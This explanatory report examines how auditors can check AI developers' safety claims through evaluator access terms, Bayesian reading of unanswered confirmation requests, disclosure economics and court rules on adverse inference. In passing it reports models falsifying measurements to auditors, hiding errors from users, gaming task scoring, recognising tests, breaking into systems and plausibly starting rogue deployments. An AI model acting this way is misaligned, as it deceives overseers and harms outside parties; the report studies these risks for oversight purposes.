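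A developer may also release a related model alongside the one that was tested. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more capable GPT-5.4 Pro. A forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, points out that only Thinking had a system card and argues that OpenAI had apparently released Pro without any safety tests. Apollo's list also includes only GPT-5.4 Thinking. The statement "outside experts tested GPT-5.4" would be true but would mislead a customer who bought Pro.

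Evaluators often get little time. The Substack writer miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists at least nine outside testers for one developer, none of which had continuous access for more than three weeks before release. Most of the nine covered only a few risks each, so a long list of testers does not mean that several checked the same result.

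The claims a tester can confirm depend on which version of the model it can test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, and that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. AISI could use this result to confirm that the model has this ability, but it would need a different test to confirm that the guardrails stop customers from using that ability.

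Even a single-number test result needs some explanation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The playbook recommends that evaluators report the tested configuration, the computing budget and their checks for such problems. OpenAI wrote this advice for published reports, but an auditor could turn most of it into questions for a confirmation request.

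### Matching a system card with the evaluators' pages

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model about its abilities, risks and safety tests. Anyone can compare the card with what the evaluators have published, and an auditor can do this before sending any requests. The evaluator's own index is a good place to start. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, for instance, includes a dated list of its model evaluations and marks those it did in partnership with a developer.

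OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. It has one section on Apollo's evaluation and two on AISI's. Apollo's list includes a short entry on the model, and METR (2026) published a page about its own tests.

| Fact | What the evaluators have published | What to check in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Both name only Sol. METR had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. | Whether OpenAI applies the results to Terra or Luna |
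| Dates | METR's page bears the date 26 June and Apollo's entry 9 July, which may be weeks after the tests. | When the testing took place, and for how long |
| Access | METR could query the model, read its raw reasoning and see OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. | Whether the other evaluators had the same access |
| Findings | Apollo found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. | Whether OpenAI keeps the comparison in its summary |

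The last row matters most for judging whether a summary is fair. It would be fair to write "Apollo found no sign that Sol was substantially riskier than earlier models", but not "Apollo found Sol safe", because Apollo's conclusion was about relative risk. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has since reported that during training Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. This does not contradict Apollo's conclusion, but it would make the second summary look very bad.

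The card puts Apollo's work under the heading "Sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo's own entry lists strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. The difference may only be in the labels, but a careful reader would check that the section covers all three.

Evaluators sometimes publish a fuller account elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than an earlier model, o3. It also reports that GPT-5 would submit falsified measurements to auditors and break explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. A summary that mentioned only the improvement would be accurate but omit findings that most readers would want to know about.

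Agreement between a developer's account and an evaluator's is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer may have reviewed both. METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's page on Sol. An auditor who wants the evaluator's own view therefore has to ask for it privately, with the developer's consent.

### Apollo's declined assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

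Apollo Research reports only that it "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. The entry gives no reason, and the other 15 entries on Apollo's list all include a finding.

Anthropic's system card for the model explains why Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo judged that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which it expected to take a long time. The card adds that readers should not treat the testing as evidence either way about the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developer intends.

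Without that explanation, readers could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Some might see Apollo listed among the testers, with no complaint from it, and assume that the model had passed. Others might compare Apollo to an accountant who refuses to sign a company's accounts, and suspect that it had found a serious problem.

Accountants distinguish an adverse opinion, which means that the accounts are materially wrong, from a disclaimer of opinion, which means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to judge. Apollo's decision resembles a disclaimer. For an auditor checking Anthropic's safety claims, it is a scope limitation, meaning that one source of evidence is missing for a reason the auditor knows.

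The model's awareness of being tested is probably not the whole explanation. In May 2026 Apollo did publish findings on Meta's Muse Spark, although it had observed a higher rate of such awareness in that model than in any before it. The amount of time Apollo had for new experiments may also explain why it published findings in one case and not the other. It would be useful to ask Apollo how much longer it needed and whether it requested an extension.

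An evaluator can also publish a result together with the reason to doubt it. Apollo's tests gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to do badly, because high scores might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But according to OpenAI, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its newest flagship shows more signs of recognising tests than the previous one.

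### Apollo's terms inside OpenAI

If a model behaves well only when tested, assessors can look at how it behaved in training and everyday use, which requires access to the developer's records. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to place assessors inside the company. The four are Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

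Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes Apollo's account of the terms. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. No model has attempted it during internal use at OpenAI.
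4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will see relevant training code, data and results, and can query intermediate checkpoints. But UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. This restriction matters most for the third claim, a completeness claim. If the agreed period were March to June, Apollo could report that it found no attempts in those months, but it could not confirm that there were none in July.

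OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, from the two reports Apollo plans to publish, but not merely because a finding looks bad. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

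The strictest rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for ten days in September. The case is invented, but under the published terms it would go roughly like this:

1. Apollo looks for independent proof, for example a gap in the monitoring logs. If it finds one, it can report the gap without OpenAI's backing for the engineer's statement.
2. If it finds no proof, it can ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, a statement in which the company vouches for what the engineer said.
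3. If OpenAI gives the attestation, Apollo can publish the information.
4. If OpenAI declines, Apollo cannot publish it, but it can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

An ordinary secrecy agreement would have kept the engineer's remark from readers without their knowing that anything was missing. Here they could learn that Apollo asked for a statement about monitoring in September and that OpenAI would not give one.

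They would still not know that the monitor was off. The engineer may have been mistaken, or OpenAI may have been unable to establish the facts in time. Apollo is also allowed, but not required, to report a refusal. An auditor could ask Apollo how many attestations it requested for each of the four claims and how many OpenAI declined, since one refusal out of 30 requests would mean something very different from ten refusals.

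The rule has no effect on conversations that never take place. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list. An employee who wanted to report something awkward might well give up at that point, and there would be no declined attestation to publish.

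Any attestation OpenAI gives is still the developer's own word. Financial auditors collect similar written statements from a company's managers. They do not treat these statements as sufficient evidence on their own, but they treat a refusal to sign one as a scope limitation.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a comparable arrangement for access. Transluce may request more access during its six weeks at the company, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, so at least one body besides OpenAI's management can see what the public version leaves out.

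### The dispute over employee-like access

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Many safety researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the November programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, whose group had searched public websites for traces of OpenAI's agents, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders see what they have missed.

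Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had recently fired him and two others who worked on safety, so he may have a grievance. But statements from two of the assessors support his point. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

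OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, says the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims. The company adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge.

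The critics are right about the promise, but whether the narrower access is good enough depends on the claim. To judge whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo mainly needs the training data, the scores and the checkpoints, and it will get at least some of these. Reading messages that nobody selected for it would help Apollo a great deal in judging whether anything is missing from the records.

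### What METR's Frontier Risk Report left out

Earlier in the year, METR had tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report, and METR wrote it. They had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

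Even under these terms, METR judged that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made such deployments very hard to stop.

Readers learned less about what the companies had held back. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Any company could also have left the project silently before approving its information, so readers can't tell whether the four participants named in the report were the only ones to begin it.

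| Arrangement | What the developer could control | Would readers learn of a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's page on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The whole text, through review and approval | They learn that OpenAI had to approve the text, but not whether it changed anything. |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Each non-public fact about itself | Only if METR judged the missing fact highly relevant |
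| Apollo's pilot, November 2026 | Confidential information and unproven statements by employees | Yes, if Apollo chooses to report it |
| Transluce's pilot, November 2026 | Extra access, non-public information, results on internal-only models | Yes for declined access, which Transluce has said it will report |

The dates in the table do not show steady progress. METR's page on Sol came out a month after the Frontier Risk Report, but under tighter control by the developer. An auditor therefore has to ask about the terms of each piece of work, even when the evaluator and developer are the same as before.

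### Payment, secrecy and future access

Payment is the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. The news site Infobae reports that Apollo and Goodfire accept payment in the November programme, while METR and Transluce do not, though they may take free computing credits.

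An evaluator whose fee does not depend on the result still hopes for another contract. Twelve of the 16 entries on Apollo's list concern OpenAI models, which suggests that Apollo would lose a large part of its work if it lost OpenAI's goodwill, although the list counts evaluations rather than income. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, and because Goodfire's main audience in the programme is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire may do that work very well, but an auditor should give less weight to its word on a disputed claim.

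METR's experience suggests that refusing payment does not solve the problem. METR says the need for good relations with the companies, which the Hugging Face investigators also acknowledged, influenced both the silent exit option and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Other donors can replace one developer's money, but only that developer can give an evaluator access to its unreleased models. Dependence on future access is therefore probably the more serious threat, and it affects both paid and unpaid evaluators.

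That dependence probably affects some answers more than others. An evaluator would risk its reputation by giving a false date or naming the wrong checkpoint, and the developer's records could expose the error. It would risk much less by politely agreeing that the published summary is fair. Auditors can rely fairly heavily on evaluators for the first four of the six listed facts. For the last two, they should ask for the evaluator's full private report and compare it with the summary themselves.

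Secrecy agreements could stop such a report from reaching the auditor. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, both the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement are OpenAI's confidential information. Assessors also need written approval before they publish or disclose research based on their work. An assessor bound by such terms might be unable to tell an auditor what it found, or even which clause prevents it from answering.

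The auditor should therefore ask the developer for written consent for the evaluator to answer all six questions and share its unredacted report in confidence. The consent should also cover the evaluator's contract, because an auditor who has not seen it cannot tell whether the evaluator is withholding information out of caution or because the contract forbids disclosure.

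## How much an unanswered request should change a belief

An evaluator may leave an auditor's request unanswered because its contract forbids it to discuss its results. A cloud provider may do the same because its legal department is cautious, and a small company because its owner never opened the e-mail. The auditor sees only that no answer came. How much more the auditor should doubt the developer's claim depends on how often such a party stays silent when the claim is false and how often it does so when the claim is true.

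### From silence to odds

The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Applied to a false claim and then to a true one, it gives:

> P(false, given silence) = P(silence, if false) × P(false) ÷ P(silence)
>
> P(true, given silence) = P(silence, if true) × P(true) ÷ P(silence)

Both lines contain the overall probability of silence, so it disappears when the top line is divided by the bottom one. What remains is a statement about odds, meaning the chance that the claim is false divided by the chance that it is true:

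> odds after silence = odds before × likelihood ratio of silence

The likelihood ratio is the share of requests that go unanswered when the claim is false, divided by the share that go unanswered when it is true. A 10% chance that a claim is false means odds of 1 to 9. To turn odds back into a probability, the auditor divides the odds by one plus the odds.

Suppose an auditor initially puts the probability that a claim is false at 10%, based on everything else known about the developer. The table shows three cases with invented rates. Its fourth column is based on 1,000 such claims, 100 false and 900 true.

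| Case | Silent if false | Silent if true | Silences among 100 false and 900 true claims | Likelihood ratio | Chance of falsehood after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A provider that never answers such requests | 100% | 100% | 100 and 900 | 1 | 10% |
| A positive request to a party that usually replies if the claim is true | 60% | 20% | 60 and 180 | 3 | 25% |
| A negative request | 70% | 98% | 70 and 882 | 0.71 | About 7% |

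According to the Journal of Accountancy, the US federal government and some companies have a policy of not responding to confirmation requests. Because they never answer, their silence is not evidence for or against a claim.

An unanswered positive request raises the auditor's estimate of the probability that the claim is false from 10% to 25%, so the claim is still three times as likely to be true as false. If silence raises suspicion, a reply must lower it, even before anyone reads it. This party replies to 40% of requests about false claims and 80% of those about true ones, so a reply halves the odds that the claim is false and lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%.

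With the negative request, silence is mildly reassuring. Only 30% of false claims draw an objection, so most go unchallenged, as do nearly all true ones. An objection would be far more informative. Its likelihood ratio of 15 (30% ÷ 2%) would raise the probability that the claim is false from 10% to about 63%.

Silence after a positive request can also be reassuring. A provider might ignore routine letters but protest if a customer had misrepresented its service. If it stayed silent 20% of the time when the claim was false and 60% of the time when it was true, silence would lower the probability that the claim was false from 10% to about 4%. The auditor therefore has to consider the particular party before deciding whether its silence makes the claim more or less likely to be true.

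The more often third parties ignore letters about true claims, the less their silence can count against a claim. Its weight as evidence depends on the ratio of the rate of silence for false claims to the rate for true claims. The first rate can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the second. If third parties ignore 20% of letters about true claims, the ratio is at most 5, and silence can raise a 10% probability that a claim is false to no more than about 36%. Raising it above 50% would require a ratio above 9, which is possible only if they answer more than eight in nine letters about true claims.

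### How often people reply and notice errors

Accountants debated whether silence meant agreement long before they studied the question empirically. Sauls's *On the Problems of Nonresponse and Improper Response to Confirmation Requests* (1969) recounts an unnamed practitioner's claim in 1935 that a debtor who disagreed with the stated balance would be "sure to reply". The textbook *Montgomery's Auditing* later warned against that assumption. But Yeary's *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable* (1975) quotes a passage from the same textbook that allows auditors to treat silence after a negative request as acceptance.

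Yeary points out that recipients may also stay silent because they don't know whether the balance is right. His remedy is to send letters with deliberate errors and count how many recipients object, a method others had already tried.

Gordon Davis, John Neter and Roger Palmer ran an early experiment of this kind with customers of a large Minnesota bank. They printed a code number under the balance on each customer's statement, then asked 350 customers to confirm the balance and the code. The code was wrong in 200 of the letters. Sauls reports that customers returned 183 of these, and that about 36% of those who did so failed to note the discrepancy.

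About 117 customers caught the error, 66 returned the letter without catching it, and 17 did not reply. Mistaken agreement was roughly four times as common as silence. If customers with correct codes also replied about 92% of the time, a reply reporting no error would lower a 10% suspicion of an error only to about 4%. The test may understate how carefully bank customers check, because they have more reason to check their money than a code. But a cloud provider also has no money at stake in its customer's public statements, and might check them just as casually.

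Answers are much more accurate when people look things up. In E. Scott Maynes's 1963 survey of credit union members, which Yeary describes, 85% of respondents told to consult their records gave their savings balance to within 1%, compared with 49% of those told not to consult them. This supports the model letter's request for the name of the records used.

None of these studies gives a likelihood ratio for a silent cloud provider, but their reply rates show how low the upper limit on that ratio can be. The next table uses three of their non-reply rates as stand-ins for the rate of silence when a claim is true.

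| Where the rate comes from | Share who did not reply | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Most that 10% could become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers with wrong codes | 17 of 200, or 8.5% | 11.8 | 57% |
| Customers in one small-company audit that Sauls describes | 30 of 108, or 28% | 3.6 | 29% |
| Credit union members in the Maynes survey | 41.5% | 2.4 | 21% |

The top row gives silence the most weight as evidence, and probably too much, because it assumes that every party hiding a false claim would stay silent. In the experiment, more than nine in ten customers with a wrong code replied.

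Sauls sent correct and incorrect letters to depositors at a Michigan credit union and borrowers from a Chicago bank. His most relevant hypothesis here was that both kinds of letter would go unanswered equally often, which would mean a likelihood ratio of 1. He concluded that missing replies, though common, might not distort auditors' estimates, but that careless agreement was a problem auditors had to deal with. This fits a ratio near 1, at least for people who had no part in causing the error and nothing to gain by hiding it.

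There is little newer evidence. In 2023 the PCAOB described research on confirmation as limited, and it relied for much of its summary on a 2008 review by Paul Caster, Randal Elder and Diane Janvrin. They wrote that "anecdotal evidence and some research suggest confirmation response rates are declining". The PCAOB's summary gives no current rate. If replies have become rarer for reasons unrelated to the truth of the claim, such as fear of fraudulent e-mail, an unanswered request should change a belief less now than in the 1960s.

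A late reply is not in itself a reason for suspicion. *An investigation of confirmation response timing* re-examined data from an earlier field experiment and found that recipients with more transactions took longer to answer. Neither the presence nor the size of an error in the letter affected the timing. A busy metering department may need more than three weeks, so an auditor who counts it as silent the day after the deadline will overstate how often honest parties fail to reply.

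An auditor can make silence more informative by making it easier to reply. If a clear question and a valid consent letter cut silence on true claims from 20% to 10%, while parties with something to hide still stay silent 60% of the time, the ratio of the two rates doubles from 3 to 6. Another article in the Journal of Accountancy suggests enclosing supporting information, such as a monthly statement, which may make recipients more likely to reply and to spot discrepancies. For a compute claim, both the letter and the enclosure should leave out the developer's total.

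There appear to be no published reply rates for cloud providers or AI evaluators. If an auditor thinks that 50% to 80% of them would stay silent about a false claim, and 20% to 50% about a true one, then silence would be between 1 and 4 times as likely when the claim is false. If the auditor initially saw a 10% chance that the claim was false, getting no reply should put that chance between 10% and 31%. This range is wide, but a single figure would misleadingly imply that somebody had measured the rates.

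### Five silences with one cause

Suppose the auditor writes to five cloud providers and none of them reply, and each silence has a likelihood ratio of 3. The auditor can multiply the five ratios together only if the silences are independent, meaning that if the auditor already knew whether the claim was true, one provider's silence would not make another's more likely. In that case the combined ratio is 243, which raises a 10% suspicion to 96%.

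Unanswered requests often share a cause. The PCAOB notes that many financial institutions and other companies advise customers not to answer unsolicited letters about their accounts, and that most financial institutions reply only through a specified intermediary. An auditor who mails letters to five such banks should expect no replies, whether or not the company has told the truth. If five cloud providers don't reply, the shared cause might be a consent letter with the wrong date, a confidentiality clause in all five contracts, or a spam filter that blocks the auditor's address.

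If one cause decides whether all five reply, five silences tell the auditor no more than one would. At the original rates, the likelihood ratio stays at 3 and the auditor's suspicion rises to 25%.

A smaller risk of a shared cause can do even more damage to the inference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the consent letter is faulty, in which case no provider will reply. If the letter is sound, the providers act independently, each staying silent 60% of the time when the claim is false and 20% when it is true. The chance of five silences is then:

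> if false: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60⁵ = 0.170
>
> if true: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20⁵ = 0.100

The ratio is only 1.7, and the auditor's suspicion rises to about 16%. Under the same assumptions, one unanswered letter would have raised it to 20%, so the auditor has less reason to suspect the developer after five silences than after one. Five honest providers would hardly ever all ignore a sound letter by chance, so the most likely explanation is a problem with the letter.

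If four providers stay silent and the fifth answers, the consent letter must have worked, so the four silences again count separately. The ratio becomes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × ½, or about 40, and the suspicion rises to 82% before the auditor has read the reply. That figure is too high because real providers are never quite so independent, but an auditor should still investigate four silences and a reply much more closely than five silences.

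The developer may be the shared cause of the non-responses. If it asked all five providers not to respond, their silence is evidence of a single decision by the developer. That decision counts against the developer's claim only to the extent that developers making false claims do this more often than developers making true ones.

### Arguments from silence

Historians make the same kind of inference when a writer fails to mention something. Pliny the Younger wrote two letters to Tacitus about the eruption of Vesuvius, which he had seen from across the bay, but he didn't mention the destruction of Pompeii in either. A reader who had only the letters might conclude that the town survived.

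The philosopher Timothy McGrew analysed such reasoning with Bayes' theorem in *The Argument from Silence* (2014). On his account, a writer's silence is evidence against an event only to the extent that the writer would probably have mentioned it if it had happened. He is wary of these arguments because scholars easily overestimate that probability. Writers leave out important events for reasons later readers can't guess.

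In a 2009 paper, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober argues against the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If an observation is more likely when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, failing to make that observation counts against the hypothesis, though perhaps only slightly. In one of his examples, finding a fossil of an intermediate form between two species would be strong evidence that they share an ancestor, but failing to find one is weak evidence that they don't, since few organisms leave fossils.

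The invented negative request was lopsided in the same way, with a likelihood ratio of 15 for an objection and 0.71 for silence. McGrew and Sober essentially agree on the mathematics but differ in emphasis. McGrew's caution seems more useful for an auditor, because it is tempting in an audit to read a great deal into a missing reply.

Both accounts lead the auditor to ask whether the party would have known and whether it would have spoken. The situation the auditor asks about depends on the type of request. Someone who is reassured by silence after a negative request assumes the party would have objected if the claim were false, while someone who is alarmed by silence after a positive request assumes the party would have confirmed the claim if it were true.

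Suppose the recipient of a negative request has a 50% chance of reading the letter, an 80% chance of holding the relevant records if it does, and a 75% chance of checking them and objecting if it holds them. The chance of an objection to a false claim is then 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 30%, which is the rate in the first table. Silence is almost worthless as evidence at that rate, even though each step has at least a 50% chance of success. If each step had a 95% chance, the chance of an objection would be 86%, and silence would lower a 10% suspicion to under 2%.

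The argument fails if any one of its steps is weak. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, so their silence before Anthropic contacted them was no evidence that nothing had happened. Similarly, a provider that can't see what its chips were computing would stay silent about the purpose of a run whether or not the developer had described it truthfully. Sober illustrates this with the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net. If the mesh is wide enough to let small fish escape, a catch without small fish is no evidence that there are none in the sea.

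### When silence should reveal bad news

A developer that declines to let anyone check its claim knows that people will interpret the refusal. This can make its silence far more revealing than that of Pliny, who was not trying to influence an auditor. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why in separate 1981 papers.

In a simple example, a seller has a product with a quality grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller knows the grade and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing, but cannot fake the proof. Buyers know all this except the grade, and they pay according to the grade they expect.

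1. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect the average grade, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by proving it, so they speak up.
2. Buyers now know that a silent seller has at most a 3, and expect the average of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2. Sellers with a 3 would do better by proving it.
3. Buyers now expect the average of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. Sellers with a 2 speak up as well.
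4. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak, so buyers conclude that a silent seller has the worst grade.

Economists call this unravelling. Everybody with good news discloses it, so under the earlier rule the rate of silence for true claims falls to zero and the likelihood ratio grows without limit.

The cost of proof can stop the process early, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 for companies deciding whether to disclose information to investors. Suppose proving a grade costs the seller the equivalent of 1.25 grades. Sellers with a 5 still prove their grade, and then sellers with a 4 do too. Buyers then expect a 2 from anyone who stays silent. A seller with a 3 would be left with only 1.75 after paying for the proof, so they stay silent, and buyers can't tell grades 1, 2 and 3 apart.

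Doubt about what the silent party knows has a similar effect. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. Suppose proof is free again, but half of all sellers don't know their grade and so can't disclose it. Buyers have to allow for these sellers, whose average grade is 3, when they interpret silence. Informed sellers end up disclosing a 3, 4 or 5 and hiding a 1 or 2. Buyers expect a grade of about 2.6 from a silent seller, and about 71% of silent sellers don't know their grade.

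*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory where neither obstacle was present. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or leave the report blank, at no cost. Another player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If the theory described the players well, receivers would guess 1 whenever the report was blank.

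Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so the unravelling began but did not finish. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about a blank report unless they got repeated feedback. For example, if senders hide every 1 and 2, the average hidden number is 1.5, so a receiver who guesses 2 guesses too high, and the sender benefits from withholding the number.

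A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. Auditors of AI developers may need similar help, because they will seldom find out whether a silent party was hiding anything, so they will get little of the feedback that receivers in the laboratory needed. But those receivers knew that the sender had the number and could report it for free. An auditor who applied the same lesson to a cloud provider, without knowing either of these things, could easily make the opposite mistake and suspect an innocent party.

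A refusal should worry an auditor more when the request is narrow and private. A developer that really paused a training run gains if the auditor believes it, but confirming the pause may mean disclosing a compute total that might be useful to rivals or to a plaintiff in court. That risk is a good reason not to publish the figure, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential. It is weaker still if the auditor asks only whether one cluster was idle in March.

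A cloud provider has less reason than the developer to confirm the developer's claim. Doing so earns it no extra money, takes staff time and may breach a contract. Outside parties also generally have no legal duty to reply, as commenters pointed out to the PCAOB. A provider may therefore stay silent whether the news is good or bad, which makes its silence weak evidence against the claim. A provider that owns a stake in the developer does gain from good news, so its silence is somewhat more suspicious if it has permission to answer.

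Dye's condition also has to be checked for each party. A developer almost certainly knows whether it paused its own large run, so ignorance is not a plausible explanation for its silence on that question. It may not know whether its agents have broken into anyone's systems, so a failure to provide a complete list of incidents is less informative. A provider knows the hours a run used but often not its purpose, so its silence in response to a letter asking about both could be informative about the hours but not about the purpose.

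The developer can remove most of the provider's reasons for silence by signing a consent letter and offering to pay for the work, so the auditor should find out whether it did so before interpreting that silence. Suppose that without consent, providers ignore 95% of letters about false claims and 90% of letters about true ones. If the auditor initially thought there was a 10% chance that the claim was false, silence would raise that only to about 10.5%. Now suppose that 60% of developers with a false claim would refuse to sign a narrow, confidential consent, compared with 10% of those with a true one. A refusal would raise the same 10% to 40%. These rates are invented too, and a 40% belief is not an adverse inference in court, but they show why a developer's refusal to let its provider answer can matter much more than the provider's silence.

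## How courts, regulators and rating bodies treat silence

If a developer refuses to let its cloud provider answer an auditor, the auditor may become suspicious but can't fine the developer or rule against it. Courts and regulators have those powers, so they have had to decide when silence should have consequences. Their rules differ mainly on whether the silent party had a duty to answer, whether it could have answered, and who bears the consequences.

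### Adverse inference in civil courts

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a court draws against a party for withholding evidence it could have given. A common American form is the missing-witness rule. According to *§ 9.07 Adverse Inferences*, the inference may arise when a party fails to call a witness who would presumably favour it. If a developer defended a lawsuit about a paused training run without calling the engineer who ran the cluster, the jury might conclude that the engineer's testimony would have hurt the developer's case.

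The rule makes sense only if the party could have called the witness. In *Graves v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court applied it when a party has it "peculiarly within his power" to produce a witness. The prosecutor in that murder trial had pointed out to the jury that the defendant's wife was absent. The law of the time barred her from testifying, so her absence was not evidence of anything, and the Court reversed the conviction.

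Some American judges think the rule is no longer needed. A federal appeals court held in *Herbert v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1990) that it has no place in federal civil trials, because either side can now question almost any witness under oath before trial. Other courts still use it.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the silent party had a constitutional right not to answer. Rhode Island prison officials accused an inmate, Nicholas Palmigiano, of inciting a disturbance. They told him he could stay silent but that they would hold it against him. He said nothing, and they put him in punitive segregation for 30 days. The Court allowed this, holding that the officials could infer guilt from his refusal to testify, although neither a judge nor a jury may do so in a criminal case, according to the American Bar Association's *Chapter 6 Legal Consequences of Asserting the Fifth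 Amendment in Non-criminal Cases* (2014). The officials also had other evidence, and the Court noted that silence alone would not have been enough to punish him.

English judges reason similarly. A Court of Appeal judgment quoted in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 260* (2025) traces the modern law to a 1972 case in which British Railways offered no evidence about the state of a fence beside its line, and so could not complain if the court drew reasonable inferences about the facts it had withheld. A developer that withheld its job logs at trial would be in a similar position.

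Lord Justice Brooke set out the usual test in *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998). A midwife had failed to call a doctor during a difficult birth, the child suffered brain damage, and the hospital did not bring the doctor to court to say what he would have done. Brooke drew four principles from earlier cases, the last of which appears in clinicalnegligence.blog's *Witnesses of fact* (2018):

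1. A court may draw an adverse inference from the absence or silence of a witness who would probably have had important evidence.
2. The inference may strengthen the other side's evidence on that point, or weaken the evidence of the party that should have called the witness.
3. The other side must first have produced some evidence on the point, however weak.
4. A good reason for the absence rules out the inference, and a credible but imperfect reason may reduce its effect or remove it.

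The third principle is stricter than the likelihood-ratio rule, under which silence can shift any starting probability. A claimant with only a suspicion cannot win an English case just because the defendant stays silent.

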